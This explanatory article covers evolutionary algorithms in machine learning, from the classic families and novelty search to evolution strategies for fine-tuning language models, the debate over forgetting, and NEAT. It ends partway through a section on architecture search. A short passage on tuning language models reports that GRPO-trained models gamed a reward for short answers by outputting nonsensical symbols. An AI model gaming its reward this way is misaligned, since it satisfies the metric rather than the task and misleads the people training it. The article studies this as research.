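# Evolutionary algorithms in machine learning and what they imply for the pace of AI progress

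## How evolutionary search works

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that repeatedly varies a set of candidate solutions, scores them, and keeps or copies the better ones. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store and test, such as the shape of an antenna, the text of a program, or the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). Engineers and computer scientists have worked with these methods since the 1960s, and took the idea and most of the vocabulary from Darwinian evolution. In machine learning, the methods are used much less than gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all current neural networks. They have drawn new attention because language models can now write the variations, and because several forecasts of rapid AI progress rely either on systems that work this way or on biological evolution as a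 precedent.

### The loop

In pseudocode the method fits in a few lines:

```
population = N random candidates
score every candidate
repeat until a score is high enough or the budget runs out:
    parents    = candidates drawn from the population, favouring high scores
    children   = changed or mixed copies of the parents
    score every child
    population = the survivors among parents and children
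return the best candidate found
```

The evaluator is the procedure that scores a candidate, and the score is the candidate's fitness. The mutation operator makes a changed copy of a candidate, while crossover (or recombination) mixes parts of two or more parents. One pass through the loop is a generation. Inheritance isn't a separate step, because each child starts as a copy of its parents and keeps most of what earned them their scores. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) says that a population's tendency to improve depends on similar candidates having similar fitness. Where this condition fails, the children of good candidates do no better than random guesses.

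Eiben and Smith also explain why the method is easy to apply in different fields. Only the fitness function and the rule that turns a stored representation into a working candidate depend on the problem. Mutation and crossover depend on the type of data (bits, real numbers, trees), and selection uses only the fitness scores.

The introduction to the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution* gives an example of evolutionary search for a neural network's weights. The search starts with 100 random sets of weights, tests the network with each set, and keeps the best 20. It fills the other 80 places with children of those 20. Crossover takes each of a child's weights from one parent or another, and mutation then replaces some weights with random new values. The search tests all 100 sets again and repeats the process. It never uses information about why a network did well.

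The smallest version of the loop, called a (1+1) search, has one parent and one child per generation. For example, it could search for the maximum of f(x) = 10 − (x − 3)², which is 10 at x = 3. The search can only submit an x and receive a number, without using the formula. It starts at x = 0, and its mutation operator adds noise from a bell curve with a standard deviation (the "step size") of 1. With invented but typical noise values, three generations run as follows.

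| Generation | Parent | Parent's fitness | Noise | Child | Child's fitness | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.00 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 5.16 | child |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.16 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 2.71 | parent |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.16 | +1.4 | 2.2 | 9.36 | child |

The search raised fitness from 1 to 9.36 in four evaluations (the starting point and three children), and one of the children was rejected. Rejections become more common near the top. At x = 0, about half of all mutations are improvements. At x = 2.2, a child must land between 2.2 and 3.8 to improve, which happens about 45% of the time. At x = 2.9, the range for improvement is only 0.2 wide and the chance drops to about 8%, because the step size that suited the start of the search is too large here.

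### Four families

Alan Turing proposed a form of genetic search in 1948, but his report stayed unpublished for two decades and had little influence. Four research traditions developed later, at first largely independently.

Evolutionary programming began with Lawrence Fogel in the United States in the early 1960s. He wanted to build artificial intelligence and saw prediction as its core. His candidates were finite-state machines, simple devices that move between a fixed number of internal states as they read symbols, and their fitness was how well they predicted the next symbol in a sequence. Mutation added a state, deleted one, or changed the transitions between states, and there was no crossover. Fogel, Owens and Walsh described the approach in a 1966 book.

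Evolution strategies (ES) began in Berlin in 1964, when Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel applied them to problems in fluid dynamics, at first throwing dice to choose the mutations. Each candidate is a list of real numbers, and mutation adds bell-curve noise to it. In (μ+λ) selection, μ parents produce λ children and the best μ of the whole group survive; in (μ,λ) selection, only children can survive. The main contribution of ES is to change the step size during the search, which addresses the step-size problem in the table above. The best-known modern form, CMA-ES, adapts the whole shape of the cloud of noise. Hansen and Ostermeier published the standard account of it in 2001. In the simplified version in *The Basics*, the next chapter of *Neuroevolution*, the algorithm takes the best quarter of a generation, moves the centre of the cloud to their average, and measures their spread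 around the *old* centre. Suppose the best candidates all lie about 2 units to the right, with a spread of 0.5 among themselves. Their spread around the old centre is about 2.06, so the next cloud stretches in the direction where the best candidates were found. The method is limited to moderate numbers of parameters because its table of spreads has N² entries for N parameters. According to *The Basics*, CMA-ES works well with fewer than about a thousand parameters and remains usable up to about ten thousand.

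John Holland developed genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan in the 1960s and published the field's founding book in 1975. He was more interested in how adaptation works than in solving engineering problems. His algorithms kept large populations of candidates, each a string of bits, and relied heavily on crossover, which cuts two parent strings at the same point and swaps their tails. A child may then combine a good first part from one parent with a good second part from the other. Selection methods vary. In a tournament, for instance, the algorithm draws a few candidates at random and the fittest becomes a parent.

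Genetic programming evolves computer programs. Researchers experimented with it in the 1980s, but John Koza's 1992 book established the field. Koza wrote his programs in Lisp, where every program is a tree, so crossover can swap a branch of one program for a branch of another and produce a program that still runs. Systems such as AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, 2025), in which a language model writes the edits, developed from genetic programming.

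The *Evolutionary Algorithms* lecture slides from Optimization in Machine Learning separate the families of algorithms by whether they represent solutions as bit strings, real vectors, finite-state machines or trees. This division is a good guide to the field's history but not to current practice, since the branches merged in the 1990s. Eiben and Smith treat them all as instances of one template.

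### Premature convergence

The function above has a single peak. If we add a higher one, the fitness at each x becomes the larger of 10 − (x − 3)² and 20 − (x − 10)². A (1+1) search that starts at x = 0 will climb to x = 3 and stop at a fitness of 10. Every point from there to about x = 6.84 has lower fitness, so the search can escape only if a single mutation adds at least 3.84 to x. With a step size of 1, this happens about once in 16,000 tries. With a step size of 2, it happens about once in 36, but the larger mutations make the search less precise near any peak.

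A population can also get stuck on one hill. Selection copies whatever scores well early, and after enough generations nearly every candidate descends from a few ancestors on the same hill. Researchers call this premature convergence. Crossover then stops contributing, because mixing near-identical parents gives near-identical children. The population can still climb, as the (1+1) search does without crossover, but it has no practical way of reaching another hill. *Searching for / utilizing diversity*, the *Neuroevolution* chapter on this problem, therefore goes too far when it describes what remains as essentially random search.

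Some remedies slow the takeover. In fitness sharing, the algorithm lowers a candidate's score according to how many others resemble it. An island model splits the population into sub-populations, or islands, that breed separately and exchange a few candidates at intervals. A candidate that scores well early can quickly take over its own island, but it reaches the others only through these exchanges, which gives them time to develop different solutions. However, nothing forces the islands to differ, and several may well converge on similar solutions.

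Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced, is more radical: it drops the objective. The algorithm describes each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers and rewards distance from behaviours it has already seen. The novelty of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, y₁) + … + d(x, yₖ)],

where y₁ to yₖ are its k nearest neighbours, in the current population and in an archive of past candidates, and d is the distance between two behaviours. If earlier robots stopped at positions 1, 2 and 3 along a corridor and k is 2, a robot that stops at 2.5 has a novelty of 0.5 and one that stops at 7 has a novelty of 4.5. Whether stopping at 7 is of any use does not enter the calculation.

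Surprisingly, rewarding novelty instead of progress towards a goal sometimes solves the problem. *Searching for / utilizing diversity* compares the two approaches on a simulated two-legged walker. Rewarding distance travelled produced a stiff, slow gait that often failed, while rewarding novelty produced falls and jumps that eventually developed into a more robust gait. In a related 2009 experiment by Mouret and Doncieux, a robot had to switch on a series of lights in the right order and scored nothing until it reached the last one. Search by fitness made no progress, but rewarding new combinations of lights led to the full sequence. In both cases, the useful intermediate steps did not look like progress towards the goal. Both cases also have a small set of possible behaviours. Novelty search does badly when that set is very large, because there are too many ways to be new.

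*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) reintroduced fitness with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user picks a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides each into intervals, which gives a grid of cells. The algorithm generates random candidates and places each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of the candidate there, and measures the child's fitness and features. The child takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or its occupant has lower fitness. The grid serves as the archive and ends up holding the best candidate found for each combination of feature intervals. If fitness is speed, a slow, tall robot stays in the grid unless a faster robot of similar height and weight turns up.

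On the function with two hills, take x itself as the feature and cells of width 2. The cell from 4 to 6 keeps its best occupant even though x = 3, next door, scores higher. In the worst case that occupant sits at x = 4, and a mutation of +2 is then enough to reach the empty cell from 6 to 8, on the slope of the higher hill. That happens about once in 44 mutations of that occupant, against once in 16,000 for the direct jump. (The example flatters the method. As Mouret and Clune point out, anyone who can step through the features directly could simply try every cell. MAP-Elites is for cases where the features show up only after building and testing a candidate.)

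Mouret and Clune report that the algorithm also tends to find a better single solution than methods that search only for the best one. They call their paper a preliminary draft, with experiments still to be redone, so the claim needs support from other work. In 2016, Pugh, Soros and Stanley tested several such methods on maze navigation and found that the benefit depended on the features used. Features related to the goal, such as the robot's final position, helped a great deal, but unrelated ones, such as the direction it faced most often, gave worse results than plain optimisation. The user therefore has to know something about what a solution will look like. The grid also grows quickly as features are added. With ten intervals per feature, two features make 100 cells and six make a million.

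### The contrast with gradient descent

Gradient descent works on a single candidate. It computes the slope of the score with respect to every adjustable number, then moves each number a little in the direction that improves the score:

w ← w + η · ∂f/∂w,

where η is a small constant, the learning rate. (When the score is an error to be made small, the sign is a minus.) On the one-hill function the slope is −2(x − 3). With η = 0.25 the search goes from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, for a fitness of 9.86. No step goes to waste, and the steps shrink as the slope flattens. On the function with two hills it also stops at x = 3, and it has no noise that could ever carry it further.

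Gradient descent needs an unbroken chain of differentiable operations from the weights to the score, while an evolutionary algorithm needs only the score. When both can be used, gradient descent is slightly faster with one variable and vastly faster with a large network. The difference can be estimated for a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. To process one token, a standard model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP (arithmetic operations). Backpropagation, the algorithm that works backwards from the error to find its slope with respect to each weight, takes about 4 more, for a total of 6. For a model with a billion weights and a batch of a million tokens, scoring one mutated copy therefore takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A gradient step on the same batch takes about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, as much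 as scoring three copies, and provides the slope for each of the billion weights.

Evolution makes up part of this gap because scoring a copy takes less memory than backpropagation, and thousands of machines can score thousands of copies with little communication. But the gap is the main reason gradient descent became the standard way to train networks. The other reason is the kind of data available. In text, every token is the correct prediction for the tokens before it, and the error on that prediction is a smooth function of the weights. Researchers have known the basic techniques since the 1980s and 1990s, but the supply of data has since grown and computing has increased roughly a millionfold.

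*Introduction* presents gradient descent as limited to small, regular search spaces and population-based search as the method for large, deceptive ones. That is hard to defend in general, because gradient descent trains models with hundreds of billions of weights. Local optima have turned out to matter much less in big networks than you would expect from pictures of hills and valleys.

Training can improve through more computation or better algorithms. Forecasters combine the two in a quantity called effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of current algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with that method is equivalent to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old one.

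### Where evolution still makes sense

Evolutionary search is most clearly useful when a problem has no usable gradient. When engineers evolved an antenna for NASA's ST5 spacecraft, they could score each design in simulation but had no formula to differentiate. The search tried thousands of shapes, many unlike anything an expert would draw, and one of them flew on the spacecraft. When the requirements changed, the engineers could adjust the designs quickly.

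The case for evolution is less clear when a score arrives only at the end of a long task. *The Basics* compares such a score to an annual bonus, where the employee knows the amount but not which of the year's decisions raised or lowered it. An evolutionary algorithm avoids this problem by scoring the whole candidate, but reinforcement learning can also handle late scores. It makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely, usually by following a gradient estimated from many attempts, and it does not need to differentiate the reward. Developers now train language models this way on mathematics and programming tasks where the only signal is whether the final answer was right. A late score favours evolution mainly when the gradient estimates are so noisy that they carry little information.

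The number of evaluations available also matters, though the evidence that Eiben and Smith collect on this is mixed. In a comparison on artificial test functions, published in 2012, conventional mathematical methods won when evaluations were few, and a variant of CMA-ES solved a broader range of problems when they were plentiful. According to a 2013 book on industrial applications, however, the niche of evolution strategies is tasks that allow very few evaluations. Both may be right for the problems they covered, since the comparison used synthetic functions and the book real design problems. Eiben and Smith call evolution "a slow learner", and they repeat a saying of the field that an evolutionary algorithm is "the second best solver for any problem". A solver made for the particular problem will often beat it, but may take years to write.

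Gradient descent is least useful for discrete objects such as program code. There is no intermediate step between "<" and "≤" in a program at which to measure a slope. Evolutionary search doesn't need a slope, but for decades this advantage helped only a little because random edits to code mostly break it. A language model can propose edits that usually run and often make sense. In such a search, the trained model that writes the edits is called the base model, and its weights usually stay fixed. Since the search changes only the programs, its operator can use a model that is available over the internet but that they couldn't retrain.

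## Evolving the weights of neural networks

An evolutionary algorithm can also search over a neural network's weights, whereas program evolution leaves the base model's weights unchanged. For large networks, researchers now search the weights mostly with a form of evolution strategies (ES) that scores many noisy copies of a network and uses the scores to estimate which direction to move the weights. This method resembles gradient descent but does not use backpropagation.

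### The update

Let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, such as the number of questions it answers correctly. F often has no usable slope. If an answer flips from wrong to right when one weight passes 2, the slope with respect to that weight is zero everywhere else and gives no hint of which way to go. ES therefore works with the average score over a cloud of nearby weights:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)].

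Here ε is a list of random draws, one for each weight, from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The number σ sets the width of the cloud, and E is the average over all draws. In the example, J is the probability that the noise carries the weight past 2, and this probability rises smoothly as the weight increases.

To find the slope of J, write x = θ + σε for a noisy copy and p(x) for the density of the bell curve centred on θ. J is then the integral of F(x)·p(x), and θ appears only in p. The slope of p(x) with respect to θ is p(x)·(x − θ)/σ², which equals p(x)·ε/σ. It follows that

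∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[F(θ + σε) · ε].

The formula uses the value of F and never its slope. In practice the algorithm estimates the average from n copies and takes a step of size α:

θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · [F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ].

In an example with two weights, F = 10 − (w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 1)². The search starts at (0, 0), where F is 0, with σ = 0.5. It draws two noise vectors and tests each one and its opposite, a common way to reduce the error of the estimate.

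| Copy | Noise ε | Weights tested | Score F | F · ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | (0.5, −0.2) | 2.31 | (2.31, −0.92) |
| 2 | (−1, 0.4) | (−0.5, 0.2) | −2.89 | (2.89, −1.16) |
| 3 | (0.2, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | 1.34 | (0.27, 1.34) |
| 4 | (−0.2, −1) | (−0.1, −0.5) | −1.86 | (0.37, 1.86) |

The last column adds up to (5.84, 1.12), and dividing by nσ = 2 gives an estimate of (2.92, 0.56). The true slope is (6, 2), so the estimate is too short and points about 8 degrees off. With α = 0.5, the new weights are (1.46, 0.28), and the score rises from 0 to 7.11. No copy survives into the next generation, but all four helped determine the new parent's weights, including the two that scored worse than the old parent.

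### More weights, more error

Four copies give a decent direction for two weights, but for a large network, nearly all of the estimate is error. Suppose the score is close to linear around θ, with slope vector g. A noise vector ε tested together with its opposite contributes (g·ε)ε to the estimate. With d weights, ε has a length of about √d and is almost at right angles to g, so the contribution has a useful part about as long as g and a random part about √d times longer. Averaging over N independent draws shrinks the random part by a factor of √N, so the ratio of error to signal is about √(d/N). For a billion weights and 30 draws, this ratio is roughly 5,800.

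The width of the cloud also matters, because a noise vector with d entries moves the copy by about σ√d. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, under mild conditions on the score, the ES update approaches the true slope as networks grow if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some smooth functions.

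The error does not always do damage, however. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a linear regression with every input duplicated. The number of weights doubles, but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once its noise and learning rate are halved. The difficulty depends on the number of directions in which the score changes. Small random movements in the other directions do no harm.

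### Sharing the work

ES also needs many copies of the network, but they are unusually easy to spread over many machines. In ordinary distributed training, each machine computes a gradient with one number per weight, and the machines have to combine their gradients. For a billion weights at two bytes each, that is 2 gigabytes per machine and step. Salimans and colleagues reduced this to a single number. Every worker starts with the same weights and has the random seeds of all the others. It adds its own noise to the weights, scores the resulting copy and broadcasts the score. It then regenerates the others' noise from their seeds and computes the same update as every other worker.

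ES has another advantage when a score arrives only after many actions. Reinforcement learning usually explores by randomising every action, and Salimans and colleagues show that the variance of a simple gradient estimate (the square of its typical error) then grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. ES draws its noise once, before the first action, so this source of error doesn't grow with the length of the task. Reinforcement learning can reduce the problem, for example by giving less weight to distant rewards, but such methods can bias the estimate.

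### From CMA-ES to OpenAI's experiments

CMA-ES cannot work at this scale, because its table of spreads would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a network with 7 billion weights. The estimator above comes from natural evolution strategies, which Daan Wierstra and colleagues introduced in 2008. They treated the cloud as a probability distribution and adjusted its centre and spread by following the slope of the expected score. Salimans and colleagues, then at OpenAI, adjusted only the centre and kept σ fixed, because they saw no benefit in adapting it.

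The best-known task in "Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" was teaching a simulated humanoid to walk in three dimensions. Evolution strategies (ES) took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 cores and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores in total. The paper gives a time of about a day for the best reinforcement learning methods of the period. On 51 Atari games, ES needed about an hour per game on 720 processors and did better than A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 23 games and worse on 28. It used about as much computation as A3C but three times as many frames of play. On the harder of the other simulated robots, it needed up to eight times as much experience as the reinforcement learning baseline. ES therefore reduced waiting time, but this depended on having many processors and a simulator that took little computation to run.

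The method was also unreliable at first. On some games, nearly every noisy copy pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, so the scores gave no information about which changes to the weights helped. Salimans and colleagues fixed this by changing how the network normalised its inputs.

### Tuning language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) showed that ES can fine-tune language models with billions of weights. Most researchers had assumed it would fail at that size, and for several years they had applied it only to networks with at most a few million weights. The team added noise to every weight and changed the basic algorithm only to save memory and to rescale the scores within each generation. Most surprisingly, they used only 30 copies of the model per update.

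Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target number. They compared ES with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO makes rewarded outputs more likely while limiting how far each update shifts the model's probabilities, usually with a second network that predicts rewards. GRPO drops the second network and instead samples several answers to the same question, then makes the better-than-average ones more likely. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the best of five PPO and GRPO variants for each model.

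| Model | Before tuning | Best PPO or GRPO variant | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models. Qiu and colleagues used the same ES settings throughout but tuned the other methods separately for each model, which seems to favor the baselines. However, the baseline scores varied greatly with the code used. On the smallest Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached 0.5% and another 13.0%. A different implementation could change the gap between ES and the baselines by more than the margins in several rows of the table.

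The two approaches performed about equally well on mathematics, where other groups had already refined reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight model scored 53.0% on the MATH500 benchmark before tuning. Three ES versions scored 76.6% to 80.6%, and three published models trained by reinforcement learning scored 78.0% to 80.6%. ES also raised a 14-billion-weight model from 0.2% to 29.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles and a 3-billion-weight model from 2.5% to 69.5% on Sudoku, but those results have no reinforcement learning baseline.

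In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this reward by producing a few nonsensical symbols, unless the training also penalized drift from the original model. This did not happen in any of the ES runs, and results varied much less from run to run with ES. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because ES raises the average score of many models with slightly different weights, so a trick that works only for one exact set of weights adds little to the average. This is plausible, but an experiment with one reward and one model is weak evidence that ES resists loopholes in general.

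### Cheaper noise

With 30 copies, Qiu and colleagues could keep their processors busy by having each copy write hundreds of answers. That doesn't work when a search needs thousands of copies. A graphics processor is fast when it loads a matrix of weights once and applies it to many inputs, but in ordinary ES every copy has its own matrix, so the processor spends most of its time moving weights.

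Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. For a weight matrix M with m rows and n columns, they build the noise from two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with only r columns:

E = (1/√r) · ABᵀ.

When r is 1 and M has 4,096 rows and columns, the noise takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All copies can also share the expensive part of the computation. For an input u, the output of a noisy layer is

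u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ.

The first term uses the same matrix for every copy, and the second is a correction that takes little compute. Each noise matrix has low rank (it changes the layer in only a few directions), but their sum over a large population does not, so the update can still move the weights in any direction.

For billion-weight models and large populations, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES, reaching 91% of the speed of running the model without training. The speedup is not measured against backpropagation, and EGGROLL does not reduce the number of copies of the model a problem requires. When tuning a 1.5-billion-weight recurrent model on Countdown, it was competitive with GRPO and could generate 1,024 answers at a time on one processor, compared with 64 for GRPO.

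The simpler noise seems to reduce accuracy very little. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that where the score is close to linear, rank-one noise increases the estimate's sampling variance by only 0.098% for a matrix 4,096 wide. They also remove the need to test each noise vector together with its opposite. In 14 tuning experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights, with equal running time, their version beat the original in 11 and was never significantly worse.

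### The dispute over forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reported in January that tuning a model with ES makes it lose some of the abilities it had before. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on 200 Countdown examples and measured its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, throughout training. Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had.

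Abdi and colleagues also disputed the claim that ES learns better. GRPO beat ES in seven of their eight comparisons, which covered two models and four tasks. They describe the gaps as 3 to 4 percentage points, but on Countdown with the 1-billion-weight Llama model, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%. Qiu and colleagues found a similar 16.8% for ES with the same model, but their best reinforcement learning result was only 14.9%. At least for this model, the two groups disagree about how well GRPO works.

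In April, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offered an explanation for the large movement. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on four tasks in sequence (Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension), with 200 examples and 100 ES updates for each. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. If the scores carried no information at all, the weights would wander at random, and after T updates the expected squared distance from the start would be

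α² · T · d / N.

With the paper's settings (α = 0.00075, N = 30 and d of about 4 billion), this predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0, so the weights moved almost exactly as far as they would have with random scores. Yet in separate single-task runs, 100 updates of the same kind raised Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, even though, by the paper's analysis, at most about one part in 100 million of the squared movement in a single update follows the gradient.

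The random part was mostly harmless to the trained tasks. When Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO weights in various proportions, accuracy never collapsed. Results on general abilities were mixed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ES model fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, ES clearly damaged performance on tasks the model had learned earlier. In a single run with a 3-billion-weight Llama model, even 100 updates per task cut Countdown accuracy from 37.4% to 20.3% as ES trained the model on the other tasks, whereas under GRPO it rose slightly.

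The third paper, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, August 2026), reached a more favourable conclusion. Ba and colleagues tuned three models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth on harder mathematics. With equal computation, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but performance on other tasks mostly held up. For each of the three GSM8K models, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, averaged over five held-out tests, rose under ES and fell under GRPO. Ba and colleagues conclude that large movement need not cause forgetting, and that overfitting to a small training set better explains the January result.

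Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO trained on the same 200 examples in January and did not forget. It could still contribute if ES overfits more easily. Ba and colleagues mainly infer their explanation from the better results in their own experiments, which also differed in models, tasks and training length.

Ba and colleagues' ES runs also learned less. On GSM8K itself, ES improved single-attempt accuracy from 70.3% to 73.2% on the smallest model and from 77.7% to 81.6% on the next, while GRPO reached 78.1% and 84.7%. On the 7-billion-weight model, accuracy under ES fell slightly, from 91.8% to 91.0%. Because the models learned so little, these runs are a weak test of whether learning causes forgetting. Ba and colleagues also didn't train one model on a series of different tasks, the setting where Hoy and colleagues saw the clearest damage.

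The random-walk formula suggests that the number of updates matters at least as much as the number of examples. It also suggests that a larger population would help, since quadrupling it would halve the random movement at the same step size. A direct test would vary the number of examples, the number of updates and the population size separately, and compare ES with GRPO at equal gains on the trained task. For now, forgetting looks like a real risk of long ES runs with small populations, and the extent of forgetting in larger models is unknown.

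### Why 30 copies can be enough

An error thousands of times larger than the signal should ruin the search, yet populations of 30 work. The proposed reason is that in a trained model only a few directions affect the score on a new task. If r directions matter, the relevant ratio of error to signal is about √(r/N) and not √(d/N). For r = 100 and N = 30 it is 1.8. Errors also partly cancel over successive updates while the useful movement adds up, so after 300 updates in a steady direction the ratio would be about 0.1. With all 4 billion weights mattering equally it would still be above 600. (The value of r here is invented for the example.)

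Qiu and colleagues offered this only as a possibility, but later work provides some evidence for it. Hoy and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Qiyao Liang and others that the score curves noticeably in only a small number of directions during tuning. Their own measurements are consistent with this. GRPO reached similar accuracy to ES while leaving about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, and its changes to each weight matrix were concentrated in the equivalent of 60 to 103 directions, compared with about 1,100 for ES. When Ba and colleagues undid the smallest 78% to 93% of ES's changes to individual weights, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly the same.

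Ba and colleagues further argue that larger models need smaller populations. After 300 updates on GSM8K, using 16 copies instead of 64 lowered the reward of a 0.5-billion-weight model by 3.5 points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but that of a 3-billion-weight model by only 0.3. However, the larger model was already scoring about 90 after 100 updates, so it had little left to gain with any population. A harder task would show whether the larger model needs fewer copies or just had little room to improve.

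### Training from scratch

If this account is right, ES succeeds on language models because pretraining by gradient descent has already built the abilities, and tuning only has to find a small adjustment that brings them out. A small adjustment would not be enough for a network with random weights, which doesn't have those abilities yet.

Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a language model with evolution strategies. They chose a recurrent network whose weights and computations use only 8-bit integers, a design that suits evolution strategies but makes backpropagation awkward. They trained it with populations from 2 to 1,048,576, on a fixed batch of 16 pieces of text per update, and found that large populations were necessary. The best version needed 3.40 bits to encode each byte of unseen text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the standard design for language models) trained with backpropagation.

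That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers normally train transformers with more effective variants. The two networks also differed in design. Both were poor language models by current standards, since good ones need less than one bit per byte on ordinary English text. The experiment shows that ES can train a language model from random weights, though this took populations tens of thousands of times larger than the 30 copies that suffice for tuning.

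## Evolving architectures, learning rules, prompts and merged models

Evolution strategies adjust the weights of a network whose design is already fixed. A design, like program code, is discrete, so gradient descent is a poor tool for choosing it. Researchers have therefore used evolutionary algorithms to choose a network's architecture (its units or layers and how they connect), its learning rule, its prompt, and the proportions in which to merge several trained models. Evaluating one candidate takes anywhere from less than a millisecond on one processor core to several hours on a graphics processor (GPU).

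### Growing small networks

*Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) introduced NEAT, which evolves a small network's connections and weights together. NEAT represents each candidate network as a list of genes, one for each connection. A gene records which two units it connects, the weight, and whether the connection is switched on. Mutation changes weights, adds a connection, or inserts a new unit into an existing connection. The new unit's incoming connection gets a weight of 1 and its outgoing connection gets the old weight, so the network's behaviour changes little at first.

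Crossover was the hard part because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Crossing [A, B, C] with [C, B, A], for example, may give [C, B, C], which has lost A. NEAT gives every new gene the next number from a global counter, and children inherit these numbers. Genes with the same number have the same origin, so the algorithm can line them up without analysing what either network does. The child inherits each matching gene from either parent at random and the unmatched genes from the fitter parent.

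The numbers also show how closely two networks are related. NEAT measures their distance as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W,

where D counts the unmatched genes within the range of the other network's numbers, E counts those beyond that range, and W is the average weight difference between matching genes. N is the number of genes in the larger network, or simply 1 if both are small. Suppose one network has genes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and another has 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8. D is 3 (genes 4, 5 and 6) and E is 2 (genes 7 and 8). With the paper's usual settings (c₁ = c₂ = 1 and c₃ = 0.4) and a W of 0.5, the distance is 5.2. The threshold is 3, so the two networks belong to different species.

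NEAT divides each network's fitness by the size of its species, then gives each species children in proportion to the sum of these adjusted values, so a species of 50 gets as many children as a species of 5 with the same average fitness. This protects new structure, which usually lowers fitness until the weights have adapted to it. It also lets the search start with networks without hidden units and add such units only where they help.

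The main test was to balance two poles on a moving cart, with each evaluation being one short simulation. When the network received the velocities of the cart and poles as input, NEAT needed 3,600 evaluations on average, about the same as the best method with a fixed architecture (3,800). Without the velocities, NEAT needed 33,184 and the fixed-architecture method needed 169,466. Most of that gap arose because the fixed-architecture method got stuck and restarted about four times per solution, and the two were about equally fast if restarts are excluded.

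Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed the parts of NEAT one at a time on the easier task. It needed 5,557 evaluations without crossover, 23,033 when it started from random networks, and 25,600 without species. They describe the last result as a sevenfold slowdown from losing species, but that version also started from random networks, because new structure doesn't survive without species. Between the two versions that started from random networks, species made little difference to speed and mainly reduced the share of failed runs, from 25% to 5%. Most of NEAT's speed on this task came from starting with small networks, which species made possible.

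### Image classifiers and the random-search baseline

NEAT's solutions to the easier task had at most four hidden units. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) evolved only the architecture of networks with millions of weights and trained the weights by gradient descent. It used a search space that other Google researchers had designed for reinforcement learning. Every network in this space is a stack of modules called cells, which come in two types, and the search decides only what is inside each type. A cell has five steps. Each step takes two earlier outputs, applies one of eight standard operations to each, and adds the results. That still leaves about 3 × 10²⁹ combinations, counting equivalent ones separately.

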